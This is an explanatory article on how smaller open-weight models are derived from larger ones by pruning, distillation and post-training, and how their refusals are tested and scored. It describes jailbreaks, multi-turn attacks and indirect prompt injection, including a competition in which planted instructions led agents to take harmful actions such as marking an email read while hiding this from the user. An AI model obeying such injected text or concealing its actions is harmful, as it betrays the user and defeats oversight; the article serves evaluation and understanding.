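# Safety training and adversarial robustness of open-weight models derived from larger models

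## What is a derived open-weight model, and how is its safety tested?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, called weights, are billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to a prompt. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private, so customers can only send requests and read replies. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Once weights are published, the developer cannot recall copies that other people have made.

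Developers make a derived model by pruning, distilling or post-training an existing one, either somebody else's or a larger model of their own. Many do this because training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Ordinary training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This produces a pretrained checkpoint, which many papers call a "base model". It can continue a passage fluently but has not yet been trained to hold a conversation or refuse a request. The second stage, post-training, covers all training after that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce example answers. In preference training, they train it towards the answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones.

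### Three routes, and two kinds of ancestor

Pruning removes parts of a trained model, such as whole layers, attention blocks (the components that relate each word to the others), neurons, single weights, or experts (specialised sub-networks that some models switch between). The pruned model is smaller and needs less compute to run, but it usually performs worse. Further training recovers some of the lost performance.

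Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In logit distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. In response distillation, it learns from the teacher's written answers, so the teacher can be a closed model. Developers can also derive a model by post-training alone, taking existing weights and training them further, for example for legal drafting or for a language the original model handled badly.

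A derived model's parent is the model that supplied its starting weights, and its teacher is the model whose outputs it was trained on. People often confuse the two, and sometimes one model is both. For example, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth was derived from one of Meta's Llama models. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), its developers pruned the Llama model by 50%, removing a contiguous block of layers, and then trained the remainder on about 94 billion tokens with the unpruned model as teacher.

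Other models have more complicated lineages. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral AI pruned the pretrained checkpoint of Mistral Small 3.1, distilled the result, and repeated both steps to make successively smaller models, with Mistral Small 3.1 as the teacher throughout. Post-training then produced chat and reasoning versions, so the family combines all three routes. The Korean company KT used two teachers for its small bilingual model. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the student learned first from an intermediate model, about half the size of the original, and then from the original, because distillation often fails when the teacher is much larger than the student. DeepSeek made its distilled reasoning models by starting with the weights of Qwen and Llama models, which other companies had built, and training them on answers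 from DeepSeek-R1.

A derived model's parent and teacher matter for safety because refusals can come from either. A pruned chat model may keep some of its parent's refusals. A student model may learn refusals from its teacher if the training material contains any. If the parent is a pretrained checkpoint and the teacher's answers are all mathematics, the derived model may not get refusals from either. Ministral's parent was a pretrained checkpoint, so any refusals in the finished chat models must come from later training.

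### Refusals inside the weights, filters outside them

Refusal training is post-training that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. Broadly, developers collect such requests, pair them with suitable refusals, and train the model to reproduce those refusals. They then use preference training or reinforcement learning to reward refusing over complying. Some developers start before post-training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company first filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data for these two open-weight models. Post-training then taught the models to refuse, to resist jailbreaks, and to rank instructions by source, so that a system message (standing instructions from whoever runs the model) takes priority over a user's message.

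*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a standard collection of harmful requests with a scoring procedure. The paper classifies refusal training as a model-level defence because it changes the model itself. System-level defences are added around the model. One filter may scan the prompt before it reaches the model, and another may scan the answer before it reaches the user. A company that serves a closed model can make every request pass through both filters.

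Nobody can make users of an open-weight model run it with safety filters. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with access to the model can trivially switch them off. OpenAI likewise tells its customers that some of them will need to add safeguards to match the protection around the models in its products.

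In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". That is fair for filters but too strong for refusals, which come with the weights and remain until someone removes them. Many people do remove them, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, under the search term "abliterated", slang for a model altered so that it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards.

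Refusals trained into a model's weights offer little protection against someone who has a copy and wants to remove them. They protect more when a shop or a hospital runs the downloaded model unmodified and outsiders can only send it prompts or plant text it will process. Adversarial prompting tests measure robustness in this second situation.

### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is to ask the model directly for something it should not provide and check whether it declines. Recent models do so well on OpenAI's older set of these requests that the company built a harder set from conversations closer to real use. Many of these conversations run over several turns, but they are not attacks, because they contain no deliberate attempt to trick the model.

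The accuracy of a direct test depends on its list of requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 prompts that a published study had treated as harmful and found a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering that question is harmless, but the study would count an answer as a failure.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model would refuse to give if asked directly. A single-turn jailbreak uses only one message. OpenAI's jailbreak test combines known jailbreaks with requests from its ordinary refusal test, so a tester can compare results from the two tests to see how much the jailbreaks weaken the model's refusals.

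Multi-turn jailbreaks spread a harmful request over several messages. Each message may look harmless, but together they steer the model towards an answer it would otherwise withhold. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *MT-JailBench* that many safety mechanisms are most reliable when the harmful intent is explicit and contained in a single turn. A model can therefore do well on direct requests and single-turn jailbreaks but still produce harmful answers in a longer conversation.

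In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding malicious instructions in a web page, file or tool result that the model reads while doing its job. The danger is greatest for agents, which are models that can act through tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most attacks had to make an agent take a harmful action and also keep any sign of it out of the final reply. In one scenario, the harmful action was marking an email as read so that the user would miss a contract deadline. Refusal training on dangerous questions may not help there, because marking an email as read doesn't look dangerous.

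The "prompt injection hijacking" test in OpenAI's model card places the offending instruction in the user's own message. It therefore measures whether the model follows the system message over the user, not whether it resists indirect prompt injection.

### From answers to a rate

The usual summary of any of these tests is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or attacks that obtain the harmful behaviour. Lower is safer. For N test cases, with each scored 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, the formula is

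ASR = (sum of the scores) / N.

Some developers publish the complement, the share of answers that were *not* unsafe, and there higher is safer.

Safety tests can produce thousands of answers, so a separate judge model usually classifies each one as harmful or as a refusal. Simpler judges only search for stock refusal phrases. Judging is difficult because a model may open with an apology and then comply anyway. Mazeika and colleagues tested existing judges on such answers and on random harmless paragraphs, and many of the judges made mistakes.

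Using ASR alone also rewards useless models, because a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score of zero. Testers therefore need a second set of prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal).

For example, if a tester sends a model 200 harmful prompts, once each, and the judge marks 24 answers as harmful, the attack success rate (ASR) is 24/200, or 12%. Because 200 is a modest sample, the rate over all prompts of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 17%.

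Real attackers don't stop at one try. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.12 of working, the chance that at least one of k = 15 attempts works is 1 − 0.88^15, or about 85%. A tester who counts a prompt as broken when any attempt works would therefore expect a higher success rate with 15 attempts than with one, even with the same model and prompts.

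The figure of 85% depends on every prompt being equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true. Three models can all have a single-attempt ASR of 12% and respond very differently to persistence:

| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt succeeds 12% of the time | Half the prompts succeed 24% of the time, half never | 24 prompts always succeed, 176 never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 47% | 37% | 12% |
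| 10 | 72% | 47% | 12% |
| 15 | 85% | 49% | 12% |

The second column is the upper limit for independent repeats of the same attack, but an attacker who learns from each failure can exceed it. Testers can't tell from a single-attempt score which column a model belongs to, so they have to repeat the attack if they care about persistent attackers.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the denominator. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts. About 3% of some 272,000 attempts in their competition succeeded, though at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models. Many jailbreak studies instead divide by the number of goals, and count a goal as reached if any attempt at it worked. Chouldechova and colleagues found a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but the 89% was based on 392 sampled answers per prompt and the 31% on only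 one.

Judges can distort a comparison just as badly. If a judge catches a share t of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then on average

measured ASR = t × (true ASR) + f × (1 − true ASR).

Suppose the true rate in the invented case is 12%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The tester will measure a rate of about 15%. Now suppose pruning leaves the true rate unchanged but makes the model ramble, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of these rambling but harmless replies. The measured rate rises to nearly 20%, so the pruned model looks less safe when it has only become less coherent. Checking the judge's overall accuracy won't reveal this error. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems with identical true rates of 50%, yet reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

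Mazeika and colleagues found that, with phrase-matching judges, changing only the permitted length of an answer could shift ASR by up to 30%. Zhang and colleagues reran five multi-turn attacks under common conditions and found that attempt budgets and judges substantially changed which attack ranked first. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes more generally that the attack procedure, scoring rule and sampling can each change a harm rate even when the model stays the same. Rates from tests with different attacks, attempt budgets or judges therefore cannot be compared, so a rate of 12% in one paper and 40% in another doesn't establish which model is safer.

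### What a fair before-and-after comparison needs

To find out how pruning or distillation affected a model's safety, a tester has to compare the derived model with its parent. If a different model served as teacher, the tester should include it too, since the student may have learned its behavior. An unrelated model of similar size is not a suitable baseline, because its developers may have trained it to refuse quite different requests.

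A safety comparison between a derived model and its parent must use the same prompts, attack, number of attempts and judge. Somebody should also check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each model separately. Differences in the system message, chat format, sampling randomness, maximum answer length or quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory and time) can spoil the result just as easily. Tuning an attack against the parent and replaying it on the derived model is also a different test from tuning it afresh on each.

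Testing both models on identical prompts makes it easier to detect a real difference between them. Suppose the parent in the invented case gives 24 harmful answers out of 200 and the pruned model gives 32. As two separate percentages, 12% and 16% are too close to tell apart at this sample size. But the tester can also compare the models' answers to each prompt. If ten prompts went from refusal to harmful answer and only two went the other way, a split that uneven would be unlikely by chance.

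The attack must also be able to succeed at different rates against safe and unsafe models. Kaur shows that an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both gives the tester no evidence about which kind a model is. A perfect score is also limited evidence, because a model that gives no harmful answers in 200 independent trials could still have a true harmful-answer rate of up to about 1.5%.

Finally, the two models should differ in only one respect, which is seldom true of published models. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* warns that Minitron is not a clean comparison for the paper's own pruning experiments, because they differ in the amount of pruning, the choice of layers, the training data and the post-training. The warning concerns reasoning scores, but it applies equally to refusals. When a developer prunes, distils and post-trains a model before release,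 outsiders can measure the gap between the parent and the finished model, but they can't attribute it to any one of those steps without the intermediate checkpoints.

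## How is a smaller model pruned from a larger one?

To prune a language model, a developer removes some of its parts and then retrains the smaller model to recover lost performance. Nvidia has published two detailed methods, Minitron and Puzzle. Both run sample text through the parent model to find the parts that contribute least, and both retrain the pruned model with the unpruned parent as its teacher.

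Most language models are stacks of similar layers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which every layer adjusts. Each layer has an attention block, made of parallel heads, and a feed-forward network (FFN), which processes each token separately and has 14,336 neurons. Depth pruning removes whole layers, while width pruning keeps all the layers but narrows them by removing neurons, heads or channels (positions in the list of numbers).

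### Minitron

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) scores each part of a model by its activations, the values it produces as text passes through. This needs a calibration set of only 1,024 text samples, drawn at random from the training data. The method only has to run the model on these samples, while older scoring methods also calculate how the model's error would respond to changes in its weights, which takes far more memory.

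Take a neuron that outputs the value a(s,t) on token t of sample s, where each sample has T tokens. Its score is

score = √( Σₛ [ (1/T) Σₜ |a(s,t)| ]² ).

The inner sum averages the size of the neuron's output over one sample, and the outer sum combines the samples. Squaring gives extra weight to samples in which the neuron responds strongly. If one neuron averages 0.8 in each of three samples and another averages 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, the second scores 2.0 and the first only 1.4, even though the second's overall average is lower. A neuron that matters for just one kind of text can therefore be kept if the calibration set contains some of that text.

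The developer then ranks the neurons, heads and channels and removes the lowest-scoring ones from the weight matrices. The method assumes that components with consistently low activations are the least critical, according to *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes a Polish model made this way.

Muralidharan and colleagues test layers differently. They remove a layer and measure how much worse the model predicts text, or they check how little the layer changes the numbers passing through it. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) found that text prediction was a poor guide when they halved the depth of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing 16 layers chosen one by one left the model at chance (0.5) on Winogrande, a commonsense test with two possible answers. Removing 16 consecutive layers did more harm to text prediction but gave a Winogrande score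 of 0.595, so they used Winogrande to decide which block of layers to remove.

The width-pruned model has 4.5 billion parameters, the same as the depth-pruned one. Its channels were cut from 4,096 to 3,072 and its neurons per layer from 14,336 to 9,216. After equal recovery training, the width-pruned model scored 41.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 16.8% for the depth-pruned model and 48.6% for the parent. The gap between the pruned models was much smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where the width-pruned model scored 60.5% and the depth-pruned model 58.7%. The depth-pruned model was faster, running at 2.7 times the parent's speed compared with 1.8 times for the width-pruned model.

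Further training doesn't easily restore the reasoning ability lost in pruning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* reports that, even after fine-tuning, the depth-pruned model kept only 49% of its parent's score on GSM8K and 34% on a programming test.

Nvidia did not have the data Meta used to pretrain Llama, so it had to distil on its own data, where the original model worked poorly as a teacher. Sreenivas and colleagues suspect this is because the two datasets differ in which words and word pieces are common. Before recovery training, they fine-tuned the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of the new data, a step they call teacher correction. This noticeably improved the student. After this step, the teacher is not exactly the model Meta published.

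Nvidia then trained the pruned model by logit distillation from the corrected teacher. Muralidharan and colleagues had earlier pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to 4 billion parameters and compared distillation with ordinary next-token training, using the same amount of computation for each. The model scored 37.8% on MMLU after distillation and 24.6% after next-token training, where guessing gives 25%. Pruning first to 8 billion parameters and then to 4 billion raised the score to 42.5%.

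### Puzzle

Minitron's width pruning makes the same cut in every layer, while Puzzle (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) can remove attention from one layer, shrink the FFN in another and leave a third alone. The options for each layer are six versions of the attention block and nine of the FFN, ranging from the original through versions that need progressively less compute to no block at all. That gives 54 combinations per layer and, for an 80-layer model such as Llama 3.1 70B, 54⁸⁰ (more than 10¹³⁸) possible models. Nobody could build and test even a tiny fraction of them, so Puzzle breaks the problem into pieces.

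The first step is to build a library of replacement blocks. Each replacement receives the same input as the original block and learns to reproduce its output. The training loss is

loss = MSE(original output, replacement output) / MSE(original output, 0),

where MSE is the mean squared error. A loss of 0 means a perfect copy, and a loss of 1 means that the replacement does no better than outputting zeros. Because every block learns from the parent's own activations, Nvidia can train them all in parallel, on only about a billion tokens. It also trains the attention and FFN replacements separately, so an 80-layer model needs at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 of them instead of 54 × 80 = 4,320.

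Next, Nvidia scores each replacement by putting it into an otherwise unchanged parent and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Nvidia then adds the scores to estimate the damage from making many replacements in the same model.

A mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some of the variables must be whole numbers, then chooses the combination. Let x(i,j) be 1 if layer i uses version j and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

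Σ damage(i,j) × x(i,j)

while choosing exactly one version per layer and keeping the total memory and running time within set limits. For example, suppose a model has two layers that each take 10 milliseconds, and each has a cheaper version that takes 6. The cheaper version costs 0.02 in damage in the first layer and 0.10 in the second. If the limit is 16 milliseconds, the solver replaces only the first layer. Real problems have thousands of variables, but a standard solver finds good answers in seconds.

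Nvidia measures the time and memory that each block needs on the actual chips. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes the limits the company set for two models. The 49-billion-parameter Super model had to run efficiently on one H100, a data-centre processor, and the 253-billion-parameter Ultra model on eight. Ultra also had to respond at least 1.5 times as fast as its parent. Removing attention blocks and shrinking FFNs were the most useful changes in both.

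Adding up separate scores ignores how the replacement blocks affect each other. Each block also learned from clean inputs from the parent, but in the finished model it receives slightly wrong outputs from other replacements. Recovery training lets the blocks adjust. Bercovich and colleagues derived a 51B model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and 45 billion tokens of distillation raised its MMLU score from 78.4% to 80.2%. The parent scored 81.7%.

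The Ultra model needed one more step. Puzzle had removed so many attention blocks that 50 consecutive layers contained only FFNs. Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025), in *FFN Fusion*, merged 49 of these into four very wide layers. Leaving out a rescaling step, two consecutive FFNs normally calculate

y = x + F₁(x), then z = y + F₂(y).

FFN Fusion replaces this with

z = x + F₁(x) + F₂(x).

Fusion is an approximation because the second feed-forward network (FFN) no longer receives the first one's changes. It works well when those changes make little difference to the second network. Summing the networks' outputs is mathematically the same as running one wider FFN whose matrices are the original ones placed side by side, so fusion discards no FFN neurons. It saves time because the processors can do the work at once instead of layer by layer.

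Merging the 49 layers lowered MMLU from 84.2% to 82.8% before any retraining, and distillation then raised it to 85.2%. The parent produced 41 tokens per second for a single user. Puzzle alone increased this to 63, and adding fusion increased it to 71.

### How much recovery training does a pruned model need?

Meta pretrained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Nvidia's recovery budgets were tiny by comparison:

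| Parent | Derived model | Recovery tokens | Share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained checkpoint | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 94 billion | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Llama-Nemotron Super, 49B | 40 billion | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 253B | 65 billion distillation + 88 billion continued pretraining | 1.0% |

Counting the teacher's 100 billion tokens of adjustment would bring the Minitron figure to about 1.3%.

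Distillation takes more computation per token than ordinary training because the teacher has to run as well. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and running a model takes two. For the 49B model, recovery therefore took about 6 × 49 billion × 40 billion operations for the student and 2 × 70 billion × 40 billion for the teacher, a total of 1.7 × 10²². That is about 0.3% of the 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations needed to pretrain the parent.

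The pruned model needs so little training because it keeps most of its parent's knowledge. Even 2.9 billion tokens of training brought a 49B Puzzle model to 98.5% of its parent's combined score on MMLU and the conversation test MT-Bench.

The two Llama-Nemotron parents were "Instruct" models, which Meta had already post-trained for chat, so pruning could remove refusal behavior they had learned. Minitron's Llama parent was a pretrained checkpoint.

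### Other pruned releases

In September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which it had pruned from Llama 3.1 8B and then trained with the 8B and 70B models as teachers. Bercovich and colleagues later used Puzzle to make a model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It ran about as fast as Llama 3.2 3B and scored higher on a combination of MMLU and MT-Bench (74.0 versus 70.4).

Mistral used much more training to recover abilities after pruning. *Ministral 3* reports 1 to 3 trillion training tokens for models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, starting from a 24B parent. Its developers scored each layer by comparing the size of the numbers leaving it with the size of those entering. They reduced the number of channels with principal component analysis, which combines the original channels into a smaller set that retains as much of the variation as possible. The 3B model did worse than its parent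 on factual recall but better on mathematics. It scored 59.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, compared with the parent's 79.3%, and 60.1% on a mathematics test, compared with the parent's 55.8%.

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, and these offer something else to prune. In each layer, a router picks a few experts for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 384 of these experts per layer and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on, but a computer running it must hold them all in memory. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by

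score = average of (router weight × size of the expert's output),

taking the average only over tokens that the router sent to that expert. A specialist that is rarely needed but has a large effect when used can therefore score well. They delete the lowest-scoring 25% or 50% of experts in every layer, with no retraining. As *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) explains, the developer also deletes the corresponding rows of the router, which then picks the same number of experts from those that remain.

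Removing half of Kimi K2's experts lowered its average coding score only from 63.1% to 62.4%, but its average on multiple-choice tests fell from 78.0% to 64.3%. A developer who tested only coding would have thought the pruning did little harm. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) points to another weakness of such methods. They score each expert separately, so they ignore interactions between experts.

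Nvidia has since combined expert pruning with Puzzle. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) turned OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b into an 88B model by removing a quarter of its experts. They scored each expert by how much its layer's output changed without it, then used the solver to set how many to keep in each layer, which left more in the early layers than in the late ones. They also limited eight of the model's 18 long-range attention layers to the most recent 8,192 tokens. To recover performance, they trained the model with 84 billion tokens of distillation, followed by reinforcement learning. They kept the experts and router frozen throughout, so only the rest of the network could adjust to compensate for the missing experts.

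### Does pruning preserve refusals?

Pruning preserves the behavior that the developer measures when choosing what to remove. Bercovich and colleagues showed this with Puzzle by scoring replacement blocks on half of the MMLU subjects instead of by KL divergence. The resulting model scored 66.2% on the other half, compared with 64.9% for the model built using KL divergence, but its MT-Bench score was lower, at 7.57 out of 10 compared with 8.06. A developer could presumably score blocks on refusals in the same way, but Nvidia's standard methods use general text and general benchmarks.

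An average over general text can easily hide the loss of refusals. After recovery, the 51B Puzzle model differed from its parent by an average KL divergence of 0.08 per token. If one token in 10,000 belonged to a refusal, and pruning raised the divergence on those tokens by 2, a very large change, the average would rise by only 0.0002. It wouldn't rise at all if the data contained no refusals.

The published descriptions of the distillation data give little sign of safety examples. Nvidia distilled both Llama-Nemotron models on Distillation Mix, which combines the public datasets FineWeb, Dolma and Buzz-V1.2. Bercovich and colleagues list source code, Wikipedia, books and news among its contents and name no safety category. Some refusals may still be among its 224 billion tokens, but nothing suggests that Nvidia included them deliberately.

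The Ultra model's 88 billion tokens of continued pretraining came from the final phase of another Nvidia dataset. *Nemotron-H* (2025) lists its categories as web pages, mathematics, Wikipedia, code, academic writing, multilingual text and synthetic question-and-answer data. The synthetic data across all phases consists of 174 billion tokens of mathematics, 35 billion of code and 21 billion of general knowledge, again with no safety category. Continued pretraining is also more likely to weaken refusals than distillation, because the model learns to predict the text and is no longer trained to imitate the parent.

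The other releases look similar. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* reports that KT took both its 1,024 calibration examples and its distillation data from pretraining text. Lasby and colleagues calibrated on web text, code, mathematics, creative writing and tool use. For the gpt-oss model, Nvidia collected the parent model's answers to prompts from the Llama-Nemotron post-training dataset. That dataset has a small safety portion, but Bercovich and colleagues don't say whether they used that portion, and they report no safety tests of the finished model.

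A lack of refusal examples in the pruning data doesn't prove that the model lost its refusals, because abilities can survive pruning on text that barely exercises them. In one experiment, Bercovich and colleagues built a Puzzle model using only books from Project Gutenberg, most of them literary. Even without recovery training, it scored 92% as high on science and mathematics questions as a model built the same way with Distillation Mix. Each replacement block copies the full outputs of the original block, so it probably picks up behaviour that the text doesn't specifically require.

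Expert pruning seems more sensitive to the choice of calibration data. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on general web text instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, and several pruned models scored zero because they could no longer write coherent answers. Refusals could be just as vulnerable if they depend on a few experts that ordinary text rarely activates, but if they are spread across the whole network, they may survive as well as science performance did in the Gutenberg experiment.

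In 2024, Muralidharan and colleagues suggested retraining a model on part of its alignment data as a precaution when pruning it after alignment training. They didn't test the effect on refusals. Nvidia's documented recovery training for the 49B and 253B models did not include this step. Nvidia used labelled safety examples only in the post-training that followed.

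## How do distillation and post-training work?

Nvidia used logit distillation to recover performance in its pruned models. Developers also distil models without pruning them. They can train the student on the teacher's written answers or on the teacher's scores for text the student wrote.

### Logit distillation

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use a common form of the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

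L = (1 − α) · L_CE + α · KL(teacher‖student).

L_CE, the cross-entropy, compares the student with a written example answer. At each position it equals −ln q, where q is the probability that the student gives to the token that actually comes next in the example. The second term is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities, p, and the student's:

KL(teacher‖student) = Σ p · ln(p / q),

added up over every possible next token. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms, and Budathoki and colleagues set it to 0.5.

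Suppose a user asks for something harmful and the answer can begin with one of only three words. "Sorry" starts a refusal, "Sure" starts a harmful answer, and "This" starts a warning that could lead to either.

| First token | Teacher | Student before training |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 60% | 40% |
| This | 39% | 30% |
| Sure | 1% | 30% |

The KL divergence is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.39 × ln(0.39/0.30) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.30), or about 0.31. If the example answer begins with "Sorry", the cross-entropy is −ln 0.40, or 0.92, and the total loss is 0.61.

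This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are a blend of the example and the teacher's probabilities. With α = 0.5 and an example that begins with "Sorry", the blend is 80% "Sorry", 19.5% "This" and 0.5% "Sure". If the example begins with "Sure", the blend is 30% "Sorry", 19.5% "This" and 50.5% "Sure". A teacher that almost never complies can therefore produce a student that complies about half the time, if the written examples are compliant responses.

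The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the example, which only shows that "Sorry" was a good start. They also show that a warning was a reasonable alternative and that "Sure" was not. However, companies rarely give developers access to the full probabilities of closed models. Training on these probabilities also normally requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary of tokens.

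### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence changes if the two models swap places. The version above is called forward KL. It weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises a student that neglects something the teacher often writes. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability:

KL(student‖teacher) = Σ q · ln(q / p).

It heavily penalises a student that often writes something the teacher almost never would. To see the difference, compare the student in the example with another that nearly always refuses:

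| | Student with 40% Sorry, 30% This, 30% Sure | Student with 98% Sorry, 1% This, 1% Sure |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Reverse KL | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The student that starts to comply 30% of the time has the lower loss under forward KL, because it still gives probability to both of the teacher's usual openings. With reverse KL, the loss is lower for the student that has dropped the warnings and almost always refuses.

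That doesn't make reverse KL safer in general. If the teacher warned 60% of the time and refused 39% of the time, a student could reach the same reverse KL of 0.44 by nearly always warning and rarely refusing. Budathoki and colleagues use forward KL in their main experiments and repeat them with reverse KL and with a combination of the two.

### Response distillation and DeepSeek-R1-Distill

A developer who has only the teacher's text has to drop the KL term and train on L_CE alone. This is supervised fine-tuning on example answers written by another model. DeepSeek used this method to make the six R1-Distill models it released in January 2025. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, which means it writes a long chain of thought before its final answer.

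DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists the six parents:

| Student | Parent | Parent's earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pretrained checkpoint |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pretrained checkpoint |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Pretrained checkpoint |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Pretrained checkpoint |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained checkpoint |
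| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat training by Meta |

Five of the six therefore started from weights that had no refusal training, though they may have learned a few refusals from web text. DeepSeek found that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and other companies' web data could easily contain such answers too.

The training set has 804,745 examples and no safety category. Mathematics and code account for 75% of the examples and, because those answers are long, about 92% of the tokens. A "general" category, which includes creative writing, open-ended questions and role-play, makes up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens.

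The paper describes all of these examples as generated with R1, but its appendix gives a more complicated account. For about 600,000 reasoning examples, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 answer each problem several times and kept only the correct answers, discarding any whose chains of thought mixed languages or were hard to read. A refusal could hardly pass this filter, since it doesn't solve the problem. For the other 200,000 or so, DeepSeek reused part of the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, and added software tasks. Any refusals in the training set are probably in this part.

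DeepSeek trained each student on between 9 and 13 billion tokens, going through the examples two or three times. It left reinforcement learning on the students to other researchers, though it expected this would improve them substantially. With distillation alone, the student made from Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-32B itself solved 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning without distillation.

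DeepSeek trained R1 itself on the same 800,000 examples, then put it through a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers as well as helpful ones. DeepSeek didn't put the students through that stage, and the version of R1 that generated their reasoning examples hadn't been through it either.

Some refusal behaviour seems to have reached the students anyway. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) took opening sentences from the Llama 8B student's chains of thought about a harmful request. They had that student and the Qwen 7B student each continue from every opening 15 times, and scored the final answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). One opening led to average scores of 0.00 for the Llama student and 0.13 for the Qwen student. Another opening, with almost the same meaning, led to 0.98 and 1.00. The two students differed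 more on a third, averaging 0.18 and 0.58.

The two parents were pretrained checkpoints from different companies. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the students inherited the pattern from their shared teacher. That is plausible, though they tested it on only a few requests.

### The usual stages of post-training

Developers who post-train a model in full usually start with supervised fine-tuning, go on to preference training and finish with reinforcement learning. The stages differ mainly in who writes the answers and how much the model learns from each one:

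| Method | Who writes the answers | What the training signal contains |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A person or another model | The right next token at every position |
| Preference training | Usually a model | Which of two answers is better |
| Reinforcement learning | The model in training | One score for each whole answer |

Supervised fine-tuning gives the most detailed training signal of the three, because the model learns each refusal word by word. However, it includes no examples of what to avoid.

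Preference training provides that contrast. A person or a judge model compares two answers to the same prompt, and the developer typically uses the results to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. A standard loss for the reward model is

loss = −ln σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer pulls ahead. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the chat model on the pairs without building a separate reward model.

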